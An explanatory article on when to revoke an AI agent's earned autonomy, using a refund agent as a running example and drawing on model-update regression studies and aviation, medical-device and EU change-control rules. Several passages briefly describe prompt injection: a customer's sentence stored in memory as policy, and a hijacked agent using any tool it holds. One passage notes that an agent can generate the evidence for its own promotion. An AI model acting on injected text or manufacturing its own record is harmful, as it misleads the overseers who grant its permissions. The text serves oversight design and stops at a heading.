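# When to revoke an AI agent's earned autonomy, and whether it survives a model update

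## What earned autonomy is and what it attaches to

An AI agent is a software system built around one or more AI models that takes actions as well as producing text, such as paying a refund, editing a file or closing a support ticket. Earned autonomy is permission to act with less human checking, which an organisation grants an agent based on its record. Typically the agent starts by drafting actions for a person to approve. If the person keeps approving them, the organisation lets the agent carry out some of them alone and reviews the results afterwards. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry body, sets out four levels of earned autonomy and lists automated customer refunds, within limits, as work for an agent at the third level.

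Suppose an online retailer uses a customer-service agent to read complaints, check orders and issue refunds, taking 200 actions a day. At first a clerk approved every refund, but now the agent pays refunds of up to $100 without approval. After it has completed 3,000 clean actions, or fifteen days' work, the company that supplies its model releases a new one. The retailer must decide what would justify revoking the agent's permission to pay refunds alone, and whether the agent's record counts for the new version or only for the version that produced it.

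### The parts of an agent

Whose record it is depends on what counts as "the agent". Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, treat the holder of a permission as the model plus its harness, the software around the model. In the refund agent, the model reads the complaint and picks the next step. The prompt contains its standing instructions, including the refund policy. Its tools let it look up orders and move money, and its memory holds whatever it keeps from earlier cases. The harness supplies the model with the prompt, tools and memory, and carries out its decisions. The agent's configuration at a given moment consists of all these parts plus settings such as how long the model reasons before it acts.

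Any of these can change while the agent keeps its name and its credentials, the keys that let it into the payment system. The model can change without the retailer doing anything. Mistral, a French AI company, offers model names ending in "latest" that switch automatically to a newer model once it reaches general release, and its *Model lifecycle policy* warns customers that behaviour may change silently as a result. Naming an exact version avoids most of this. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind each identifier stays fixed, but adds that the systems that serve it, such as safety classifiers and request routing, can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Exact versions are also retired. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and the August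 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. The retailer can therefore delay a model change for months but can rarely avoid one altogether.

The parts of an agent other than its model matter as much, as Anthropic found with its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent continued to act with less and less record of why. On April 16 it added a line to the prompt that capped the length of replies, and a broader set of tests later showed that this line caused a 3% drop in performance. None of these changes replaced the model, and users were still opening the same product. Their complaints were at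 first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. A retailer that rents its agent would have had less information for diagnosing them.

Changes to memory and tools can be even harder to notice. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that stores untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, which then steers its later work. Similarly, a customer seeking a refund might write that "your colleague confirmed faulty headphones needn't come back", and the agent might save the sentence as policy. A tool's connection and label may also stay the same while the code behind them changes.

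### Five levels, by the role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. They name each of their five levels after what the user still has to do. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the refund agent.

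| Level | User's role | What the user does | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any point | The clerk and the agent divide the case, and the clerk edits its replies |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and acts | The agent runs the case but asks the clerk how to treat a doubtful photo of the damage |
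| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays refunds up to $100; the clerk approves larger ones |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every refund; the clerk can only shut it down |

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels. To demote its agent, the retailer therefore only has to change who must approve transactions, not what the software can do.

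Naming the role is safer than giving the level number, because the many published autonomy scales define their levels differently. At Level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, an agent consults its user as it works, while at Level 3 in the Cloud Security Alliance framework, it acts first and notifies people afterwards.

The role also affects how much a clean record shows about the agent. An approver who has stopped reading the requests will produce a clean record however the agent performs. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) raise this problem with their own promotion rule, which counts how often humans correct the agent. A low count can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer no longer checks carefully, so they recommend occasionally planting test cases to find out which. If the retailer's 3,000 actions are clean only because nobody objected, the retailer should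 find out how carefully anyone checked them.

### Why autonomy goes with the type of action

The refund agent also corrects delivery addresses, and with one more tool it could close customer accounts. Most schemes grant autonomy separately for each type of action. Weber and Taneja attach it to a skill, and *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, attaches it to a class of task. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent for operating computer networks that loses some autonomy in a category of incident after a run of failures in that category.

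Part of the reason is that some mistakes are harder to reverse than others. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on the tool and on how hard it is to roll back in practice, regardless of who approved it. The blogger shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, offers a rougher test, in which an action is reversible if a command can undo it and irreversible if undoing it takes an apology. By that test, a wrong address is reversible until the parcel leaves. Recovering a mistaken refund requires the customer's cooperation, and an erased account history may be impossible to recover. A single permission covering all three actions would be too loose for erasing account histories or too strict for changing addresses.

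The evidence is also specific to each type of action. If 2,900 of the 3,000 clean actions were small refunds and 100 were address changes, the agent has a record of only 100 actions on address changes and no record on account closures.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, instead gives each agent a single score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions, and uses it to place the whole agent in one of four tiers. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score. If accuracy is simply the share of actions the agent got right, an agent that handles 45 refunds correctly but botches two of five address changes loses four points of accuracy and only one point of its total, so the score barely reflects a serious weakness at address changes. AWS guards against the worst cases with a separate minimum for safety, which good marks elsewhere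 cannot offset, and its second tier still sends high-risk actions to a human. Judging the agent as a whole is useful for demotion, because a customer's message that hijacks the refund agent's instructions casts doubt on everything the agent does, but that is a poor reason to promote the agent on every task at once.

How finely to divide the types is a matter of judgement. If they are very narrow, the agent never gathers enough evidence in any one type to earn autonomy, but if they are very broad, a record of thousands of $20 refunds can qualify it to issue a $2,000 refund.

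### The ceiling and the level beneath it

A retailer whose agent has handled 3,000 refunds without a problem might keep raising the agent's refund limit. Most of the careful proposals cap these increases at a ceiling set by policy, which no track record can raise. In shyanming's version, the organisation configures in advance the most autonomy a type of action may ever have, and the agent's record determines how much of that it has today.

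Zhang and Zhang write the rule as

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

where $B$ is the set of effects the user authorised at the start, $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the authority that someone or something now proposes for the agent, and $P_t$ is what the agent actually gets: only the part of the proposal that falls inside $B$. If the ceiling for unapproved refunds is $500 and the record seems to support $800, the agent gets $500. Only a fresh grant from the user replaces $B$. They prove that under this rule no change to the agent can carry its protected effects past the ceiling, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every such action and never underestimates what the action will do. This is a theorem about a model of authorisation. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real agents outgrow their permissions, and a payment tool that does more than its label suggests would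 break the proviso.

No amount of good performance should be enough, for two reasons. First, the limit caps the possible loss whatever the agent's record. At 200 actions a day, even if every action were a fraudulent refund, a $100 limit would hold the damage to $20,000 a day, and a $500 limit to $100,000. Second, a record of serving three thousand ordinary customers shows that the agent can handle ordinary customers, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would handle someone who sets out to trick it. Zhang and Zhang add that the agent's own session often produces the test results and histories that would justify its promotion. For a security guarantee tighter than the ceiling, they therefore want something the agent cannot manufacture, such as an outside audit or a human countersignature.

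Capability is separate from both the ceiling and the level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework at ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do on one scale and what it may do on another. In one case, the company deliberately holds a data-engineering agent with a high capability rating to a lower level of autonomy. The distinction is useful when the new model arrives, because the supplier's announcement will be about capability. That gives the retailer no reason to move the ceiling, and it doesn't settle whether the agent should keep its current level.

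The level can also fall when nothing about the agent has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed calm markets. A severe disruption makes that assumption false, so the evaluation no longer supports letting the agent trade alone, even though its model, strategy and tools are unchanged. A product recall that fills the refund queue with unfamiliar claims would have the same effect in the retailer's case.

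### How far the comparison with an employee holds

This resembles how a company treats its staff, and people who write about agents openly make the comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately named its levels Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. Much of the comparison holds. A capable employee may still need a signature for a large payment, and a new hire doesn't get the keys to the office on the first day.

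The comparison with a clerk fails on the point that matters most for the retailer's decision about the new model. A manager has no need to retest a clerk after a two-week holiday, because she has the same judgement and much the same habits, but an agent may not be the same system after an update. AWS observes that ordinary access management sets permissions once, on the assumption that whoever holds them will keep behaving consistently, and that a prompt change or a model update can break this assumption overnight.

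Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, draw the agent's boundary differently. They locate the persisting agent in its identity record, its memory and its "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treat the model and harness as replaceable. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its identity, memory and task history intact. On their account the updated refund agent is the same agent, which is right for some purposes, since it should still know which customers are waiting for a reply. But they say their results do not establish that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, and the 3,000 actions were evidence about behaviour. This kind of continuity therefore settles who owns the unfinished work, but not which permissions the agent should keep. shyanming's view that trust attaches to a combination of task, harness and evidence fits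 the retailer better. On that view, a model swap suspends the evidence until the new combination has passed a fresh check. Feng and colleagues similarly propose autonomy certificates, which would state an agent's maximum level of autonomy and need renewal after changes.

Employees are also restrained by things that no permission system supplies. Shajari lists professional duty, reputation, career prospects and the threat of dismissal, which keep people from doing things they are technically able and formally allowed to do. A clerk who notices that the refund screen has started accepting any amount will probably tell someone. The retailer cannot count on the agent to do that, so the software has to enforce limits that an employee would partly enforce herself.

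*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that holding AI agents themselves to account requires a way to divide AI systems into discrete agents with stable goals, a division that already exists for people. The retailer might run twenty copies of its refund agent under one name, and together they would complete 4,000 actions in a day, more than the whole record so far. Because the copies share a configuration, it is fair to pool their records but not to think of them as twenty separate clerks.

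*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far copies err together. Agents answered 50 forecasting questions, and the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, against 0.40 for agents on different models. The usual formula for the number of independent judges in a group of $n$ with average correlation $\rho$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

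which turns ten same-model agents into about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents on different models into about 2.2. A market of ten same-model agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of one agent working alone. Forecasting is not refunding, and the correlation for the retailer's agents could be higher or lower. Still, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of the same thing in general terms: agents on one base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which undermines redundancy as a safeguard. A second copy of the refund agent, set to check the first, is likely to miss some of what a second clerk would catch. A phrase that talks one copy into an undeserved refund will probably work on the other nineteen. And when the supplier's new model arrives, all twenty change on the same day unless the retailer holds some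 of them back.

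## Which changes should reopen an agent's authorisation

Before changing the refund agent's model, prompt, tools or memory, the retailer has to decide whether the change reopens any of the agent's permissions. Reopening a permission means treating it as unproven until new evidence supports it. If every change sent the agent back to having a clerk approve each refund, it would seldom act alone, but if no change did, the retailer would be relying on the record of a configuration it no longer runs. The most workable method is to record the configuration that produced the evidence, list the assumptions behind each permission, and check every proposed change against that list. A change that makes an assumption false reopens the permission that depends on it.

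### What to write down before anything changes

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, lists in detail what belongs in the record. It proposes a "reliability profile" for each deployed agent, a signed summary of what the agent does reliably, under which conditions, on what evidence, and which changes would void the claim. The profile identifies the agent by its model and version, harness and policy settings, tools, credentials and roles, hosting environment, the person accountable for it, and the period when all of this was in force. Where several agents work together, it also covers who may delegate what to whom.

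The period is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can match a logged action to the configuration the agent was running. Suppose the retailer edited the prompt after the ninth of the fifteen days. The agent then took 1,800 of its 3,000 clean actions under the old prompt and 1,200 under the new one. The retailer can add the two counts together only if it has some reason to think the edit made no difference.

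The record should also describe what is actually running. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that says an agent has read-only access when its credential also allows it to write. Their profile shows the conflict, and an organisation that wants a stronger grade of assurance has to test which is true.

The second list, of assumptions, takes more thought. For the permission to pay refunds of up to $100 alone, it might read:

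- The model is the version that handled the 3,000 actions.
- The payment tool refuses anything above $100 and pays only to the card the customer used.
- Customers are private shoppers who buy a few items at a time.
- Nothing a customer writes can become a standing rule in the agent's memory.
- A clerk reads a sample of each day's refunds.

Each line is specific enough that someone would notice if a change made it false. "The agent is good at refunds" would be useless because no proposed change obviously contradicts it. Each permission also needs its own list. The list for correcting delivery addresses includes the first line above but nothing about the payment tool, so a new payment tool would not reopen that permission.

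Checking a change against the two lists can have one of three results, which Hsu and colleagues build into their requirements: the change voids the profile, requires a partial retest, or has no effect on the claim. New colours on the clerk's screen contradict no assumption, but a new payment tool contradicts the second line until someone has checked that it enforces the same limit. When nobody can tell whether a change breaks an assumption, it is sensible to treat the assumption as broken until a test shows whether it holds.

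### Evidence can stay valid and stop applying

The new model does not make the old record false. The agent did complete those 3,000 actions, and the log is as authentic as it was the day before. Shajari has a useful way of putting what has gone wrong. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and in date, and it is applicable if the present system and its circumstances meet the conditions under which it was gathered. Only evidence that passes both tests can support a permission. For a piece of evidence $e$ at time $t$, the condition is

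$$\chi_e(t) = \text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of everything that bears on the agent's authority: the agent itself, the services it depends on, its surroundings, the people around it and its recent behaviour.

In one of Shajari's examples, an agent learns from practice and rewrites its memory, its routing rules and one of its skills, which takes its harness from version 17 to version 18. An evaluation of version 17 is still valid for that version, but it doesn't apply to version 18. Version 18 may well be better, but nothing yet supports giving it the same authority.

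If the retailer discovers that someone forged part of the log, or that a test's answer key was wrong, it should discard the evidence and ask whether the permission was ever justified. It should keep evidence that has merely stopped applying, because that evidence can apply again. For example, a retailer that tries the new model and then goes back to the old one can resume the old record, provided that nothing else in the configuration has changed.

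The distinction also shows why an expiry date is a weak safeguard on its own. An approval issued last month for one year looks current even if the supplier replaced the model yesterday.

Tests designed more broadly can cover more kinds of change. Shajari allows an agent to keep its authority through a change if the existing evidence explicitly covers changes of that kind. If the retailer had tested the agent with ten wordings of the same refund policy and found no difference in its decisions, that evidence would arguably cover an eleventh. The retailer should write down which kinds of change the tests cover before anyone proposes the eleventh wording. Otherwise, the people who want the change will be tempted to claim that the old tests covered it.

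### Following a change to the permissions that rest on it

With five assumptions and two permissions, a clerk can do the checking by eye. Larger systems need a map, and Shajari proposes a directed graph. Its nodes include parts of the agent, operating conditions, tests, claims and permissions. An arrow from one node to another means that the second may depend on the first. One path in the trading example runs

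$$M_1 \to e_{17} \to C_{\text{model-high}} \to A_{\text{live}}$$

Here $M_1$ is the model, $e_{17}$ is an evaluation of that model, $C_{\text{model-high}}$ is the claim that the model has been assessed well enough, and $A_{\text{live}}$ is the permission to place real orders. A second path to the same permission starts with the assumption that market volatility stays below a set maximum, then goes through a different evaluation and the claim that the trading strategy is safe. If either path breaks, the permission loses some of its support.

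Suppose a trader replaces $M_1$ with $M_2$, which has been assessed less. In the graph, this change leads to $e_{17}$, which covers only $M_1$ and is the only evidence for one of the claims. Under this trader's policy, the agent may still analyse securities and make recommendations, but it may no longer place orders. Shajari adds that a trader willing to take more risk might let the same agent trade in a simulated account, or place real orders with a person approving each one. The owner uses the graph to identify which permissions have lost support, then applies their own policy to decide how much authority to withdraw.

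An arrow in the graph marks only a possible dependency. Shajari's software uses the graph to find the permissions a change might affect, then re-examines them, often leaving the agent's authority unchanged. The size of a change is a poor guide to the outcome. A large change needs no response if no evidence depends on it, but altering one setting can remove an assumption that the whole authorisation depends on. For example, a single number in the settings of the refund agent's payment tool enforces the $100 limit.

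The tests of this scheme cover only trading, with a simulated broker. Changing the model reduced the agent's authority, but Shajari does not report the new limits, so the fall-back to analysis and recommendations is an illustration, not a measured result. Changing a dashboard's theme left the agent's authority untouched. When the market moved into conditions the evaluations had not covered, the maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, and both recovered when the market did. Given the same loss of evidence, one policy cut orders to $1,000 and ended live trading, while another allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

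These results show that the software correctly follows the graph its designers supplied, but not that the graph is complete. Shajari leaves the discovery of missing dependencies to future research. The main weakness of the whole approach, including the retailer's handwritten list, is that dependencies may be missing. If nobody wrote down that customers are private shoppers, the arrival of trade customers will not trigger a review. A partial remedy is to treat surprises as changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of assurance for robots, lists incidents and newly discovered hazards, along with new software and new sensors, among the changes that can end a deployment claim. If the retailer has an incident that none of its listed assumptions would have predicted, that is a reason to add an assumption and check which permissions depend on it.

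### Changes that void an approval whatever the list says

Because any list of assumptions will have gaps, it helps to have a second, fixed list of changes that always reopen the question. Hsu and colleagues name six that would ordinarily void a reliability profile:

- extending the agent to a new domain, such as a new use, customer population or jurisdiction;
- adding a type of action with more serious consequences;
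- removing a critical control;
- giving the agent new access;
- rearranging a group of agents so that new paths of delegation appear;
- changing the model or harness in a way that can alter the behaviour they tested.

The last item is the hardest to apply, because almost any new model can alter tested behaviour and the retailer cannot know whether it did without running tests. Taken literally, the item means that every model change voids the profile. That seems the right presumption until experiments on the size of such effects give reason to relax it.

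In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention the opposite default, in which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it using fresh information. An automatic lapse catches changes that nobody listed or announced, but it also requires retesting agents that have not changed. Retesting is easy for refunds, since another fifteen days of work produces another 3,000 actions. But there might be only three account closures a month, so a short lapse would end that permission before the agent had gathered enough evidence to justify renewing it.

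Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates with a broader renewal rule. A certificate holds for one set of technical specifications in one environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. The developer must then submit the updated agent to the outside body that issued the certificate, along with a new "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at its certified level and no higher. In their example, a new tool that can alter a database creates situations in which the agent should ask for approval, and the old evidence about when it asks does not cover them. They expect the body to review minor updates faster, but they do not say what counts as minor, and most disputes would be about that.

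Proposals from other industries suggest which changes should prompt a new review. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to validate agents in drug development. For an agent that analyses epidemiological data with read-only access, it proposes revisiting the risk class particularly if the agent gains write access, begins to trigger steps in a workflow, starts optimising on its own or comes to influence which patients are eligible for a trial. All four changes concern what the agent can affect rather than how well it performs. The robotics survey makes a similar distinction. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which look for tasks that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Changes to the robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation of the whole system.

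Burugupalli and colleagues also rate an agent by what it could plausibly do if a control failed, given its tools, credentials and connections, and not just by what its normal workflow requires. On that view, connecting the account-closure tool immediately reopens the refund agent's authorisation, even if the prompt forbids the agent to use it. This rule is stricter than many teams will like, but it is right for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because a customer who persuades the agent to ignore its instructions can then use any tool it has.

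### How three legal regimes sort changes

Regulators faced the same problem long before AI agents, with products that keep changing after approval. US medical device law, the EU's AI Act and the US rules on changes to aircraft designs would not normally cover a refund agent, but each sets out which changes are safe to clear in advance, which need new approval, and who decides.

Advance clearance is most developed for medical devices. A manufacturer must ordinarily file again with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it makes certain changes to a device. Since the end of 2022, U.S. law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make. If the FDA approves the plan, changes consistent with it need no further application. The provision covers every kind of device, and AI software that its developer expects to retrain is an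 obvious candidate. The FDA may require the plan to set performance requirements for the changed device and to provide for notification if the device does not work as intended. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot win approval for a poor product by promising to improve it. The retailer could apply the same condition by refusing more freedom to an agent that makes too many mistakes today, even if a better model is due next month.

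The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, reaches a similar result through its definition of a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count.

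Aviation grades changes more finely, though it has no equivalent of the change plan. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the online text of the federal rules, defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. A manufacturer may have minor changes approved by a method acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it submits any supporting data. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that "the change and areas affected by the change" comply. The rest of the aircraft keeps its approval. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the quoted phrase replaced "changed product" so that nobody would think the rule required recertifying the whole aircraft. According to eCFR's *Changes requiring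 a new type certificate*, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate only when a change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation.

The aviation rule that carries over best to agents is 14 CFR 21.101, which determines which edition of the safety standards a change must meet. In general, a change must meet the standards in force on the day of the application, but one that is "not significant" may meet older ones. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, which is the same test the retailer applies to its list. Likewise, if the retailer has added forged photographs and emotional appeals to its tests since its first approval, a replacement model should face the current tests rather than the easier ones its predecessor passed.

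The regimes differ more on who decides. The FAA itself determines whether an aircraft change is significant. The FDA approves the change plan, but the manufacturer first judges whether a particular change fits it. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, so they also judge first whether a modification is substantial. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, for example by rebuilding an agent it rents, takes on the provider's duties.

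Nobody outside the retailer will classify its changes. US banks are in much the same position. Hsu and colleagues report that the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk management excludes generative and agentic AI. The nearest substitute for a regulator is a rule that someone outside the team requesting a change decides its class. A short change plan would spare that person most of the routine work. It might approve in advance any edit to the agent's tone that leaves the refund rules, tools and limits unchanged, provided the edited agent passes a test on stored past cases.

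### Small changes that each pass

Assessing changes one at a time can miss small declines that add up. Suppose the retailer compares each new version of its agent with the one before and accepts any rise in mistaken refunds of up to half a percentage point. An agent that starts with 1% of its refunds wrong can pass six of these checks in a row and end up with 4% wrong. At 200 refunds a day, that means eight mistakes instead of two.

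Manufacturers can also, deliberately or not, avoid a full review by making a series of small changes instead of a big one. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) cites a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes as the reason for its amendments. Under the resulting rule, the FAA judges each change together with all previous relevant changes to the design. The medical-device law deals with a related problem by fixing the point of comparison. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. They may compare it only with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one since altered under a change plan.

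Changes can also combine to produce a risk that none of them carries alone. The scoring formula in *VITAL* makes this easy to see:

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}$$

$A$ is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 10, and the multipliers rise as its actions become harder to undo, harder to explain and more consequential for patients. Burugupalli and colleagues score their epidemiology agent at $8 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1.25 = 10$, which falls in the "high" band, from 10 up to 20. Three changes could each raise that score. Taken separately, making the agent's outputs hard to reverse would raise the first multiplier to 1.5 and the score to 15, making its workings harder to follow would raise the second multiplier to 1.25 and the score to 12.5, and giving it some bearing on patients' eligibility would raise the last multiplier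 to 1.5 and the score to 12. Any one or two of these changes would leave the agent in the "high" band, but all three together would give $8 \times 1.5 \times 1.25 \times 1.5 = 22.5$, which is "very high". The multipliers are illustrative, as Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge, but with other values too, changes that separately leave an agent in its band can together move it into a higher one.

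The refund agent could fail in the same way. A friendlier prompt makes it slightly more likely to believe customers, a higher limit makes each mistake more expensive, and a new group of trade customers sends in claims for fifty items at once. The retailer might test the prompt on old cases, review the limit under the old prompt and try the agent with trade customers at the old limit, and find no problems, without ever testing the combination it is about to run.

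To keep accumulated changes in check, the retailer should compare every new version with the last one that went through full requalification, not just with last week's. It should keep a list of all changes since then and reread the whole list whenever it adds one. It should also require a full review at set points, such as every fifth partial retest or every six months, even if each change passed. Those figures are guesses, and a retailer whose agent changes often may want smaller ones.

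### Sorting the refund agent's changes

The table applies the procedure to seven changes the retailer is likely to face. The responses are proposals for an agent that can pay refunds of up to $100 on its own, and an agent with more dangerous tools would need stricter ones. If several changes happen at once, the strictest response applies, and the retailer should test the changes together.

| Change | Proposed response | Reason |
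|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Reopen every permission. Keep the old model in service during requalification if the supplier still offers it; otherwise a clerk approves each action. | Every permission rests on the model's behaviour. The old record is still valid but describes a different system. |
| Minor model version | Reopen every permission, with a shorter requalification built on stored past cases. | "Minor" is the supplier's description of its release and says little about the effect on refunds. |
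| Prompt edit | Run a targeted regression test if only the wording changes. Reopen the refund permission if the edit touches refund rules or the conditions for asking a clerk. | Small edits can matter: one line about reply length measurably worsened Anthropic's coding agent. |
| New tool | Require approval for every action taken with it. Retest existing permissions that use its output, and review all of them if it can write, pay or delete. | The agent has no record with the tool, and anyone who hijacks the agent gains the use of it. |
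| Memory rewrite | Trace each new standing rule to its source, then retest the types of action it influences. Restore an earlier copy if nobody can explain an entry. | A sentence from a customer can end up working as company policy. |
| Larger refund limit, from $100 to $200 | Leave refunds up to $100 as they are. A clerk approves the new band until it has a record of its own. Refuse anything above the ceiling. | The agent is unchanged, but it has no record at these amounts, and the worst possible daily loss doubles from $20,000 to $40,000. |
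| New customer group | Keep the permission for existing customers. A clerk approves refunds for the new group at first. | The record applies to the kind of customer who produced it, and trade buyers make different claims from private shoppers. |

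## What happens to behaviour when the model or prompt changes

In experiments published in 2026, updates that raised a model's average score usually broke some of the cases the old version had handled correctly, and researchers have found no dependable way to predict which ones. Reopening every permission whenever the model changes takes a lot of work, but these results suggest that the work isn't wasted. Edits to a prompt or a memory store can do as much damage as a new model.

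### How the average can rise while individual cases get worse

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's successes that the new version loses:

$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1]$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are 1 if that version handles the case correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Average accuracy hides these losses because it sets them off against gains. If the old version was right in a share $a$ of cases, and the new version fixes a share $F$ of the cases the old one got wrong, then

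$$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}} = (1-a)F - a \cdot \text{NFR}$$

Accuracy rises whenever the fixes outnumber the losses, however many losses there are.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the questions that open-weight models answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. They gave 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to Alibaba's Qwen2 and its successor, Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 missed 274 of the 999 questions that Qwen2 had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 27.4%. It also correctly answered 520 that Qwen2 had missed, so accuracy rose by 8.2 percentage points. Between Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the same test changed by only 0.6 points, but Llama 3.1 lost 277 of its predecessor's 951 correct answers and gained nearly as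 many new ones.

The study covers six updates. Five are ordinary updates within a family of models (two of Qwen and one each of Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma). Sheng and Lu treat the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was much stronger. The table gives the ranges for the five ordinary updates.

| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate |
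|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

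Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but all 30 had negative flips, where the new model got wrong something the old one had got right. The highest negative flip rate, 55.2%, came from updating Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from version 0.2 to 0.3, which Sheng and Lu class as a minor update.

These rates would overstate the losses of an agent that is already good at its job. On GPQA the old models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of their correct answers were luck, and there is no reason to expect luck to survive an update. Losses were much smaller where the old model was strong. Qwen2.5 solved 1,196 of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen3 lost only 31 of them. If the old and new refund agents each handle 2,970 of 3,000 cases correctly, the new one makes only 30 mistakes, so it can have lost at most 30 of the old successes, or about 1%.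 The retailer should expect a loss nearer to 1% than 30%, though it has no reason to expect the new agent to make the same 30 mistakes as the old one.

An update that improves an AI system can still make the person and the system worse as a team if it changes where the errors occur. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about classifiers that advise a human decision-maker. People who work with such a system learn where it tends to go wrong and check it there. Suppose the retailer's clerk knows that the agent misjudges photographs of damaged goods, so she reads those cases closely. If the new version is good at photographs but bad at late deliveries, she will still be checking the photograph cases and may miss the new errors.

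Chen, Zaharia and Zou brought the problem to public attention in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes, even though the product names had stayed the same. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Their study covered one company's service at two points in time. Researchers have since tracked many updates, counting the individual cases where a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They have also begun testing agents that carry a persona, rules and memory from one model to the next. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter that reduces the number of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The adapter requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its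 model can't use it.

### Predicting which cases will regress

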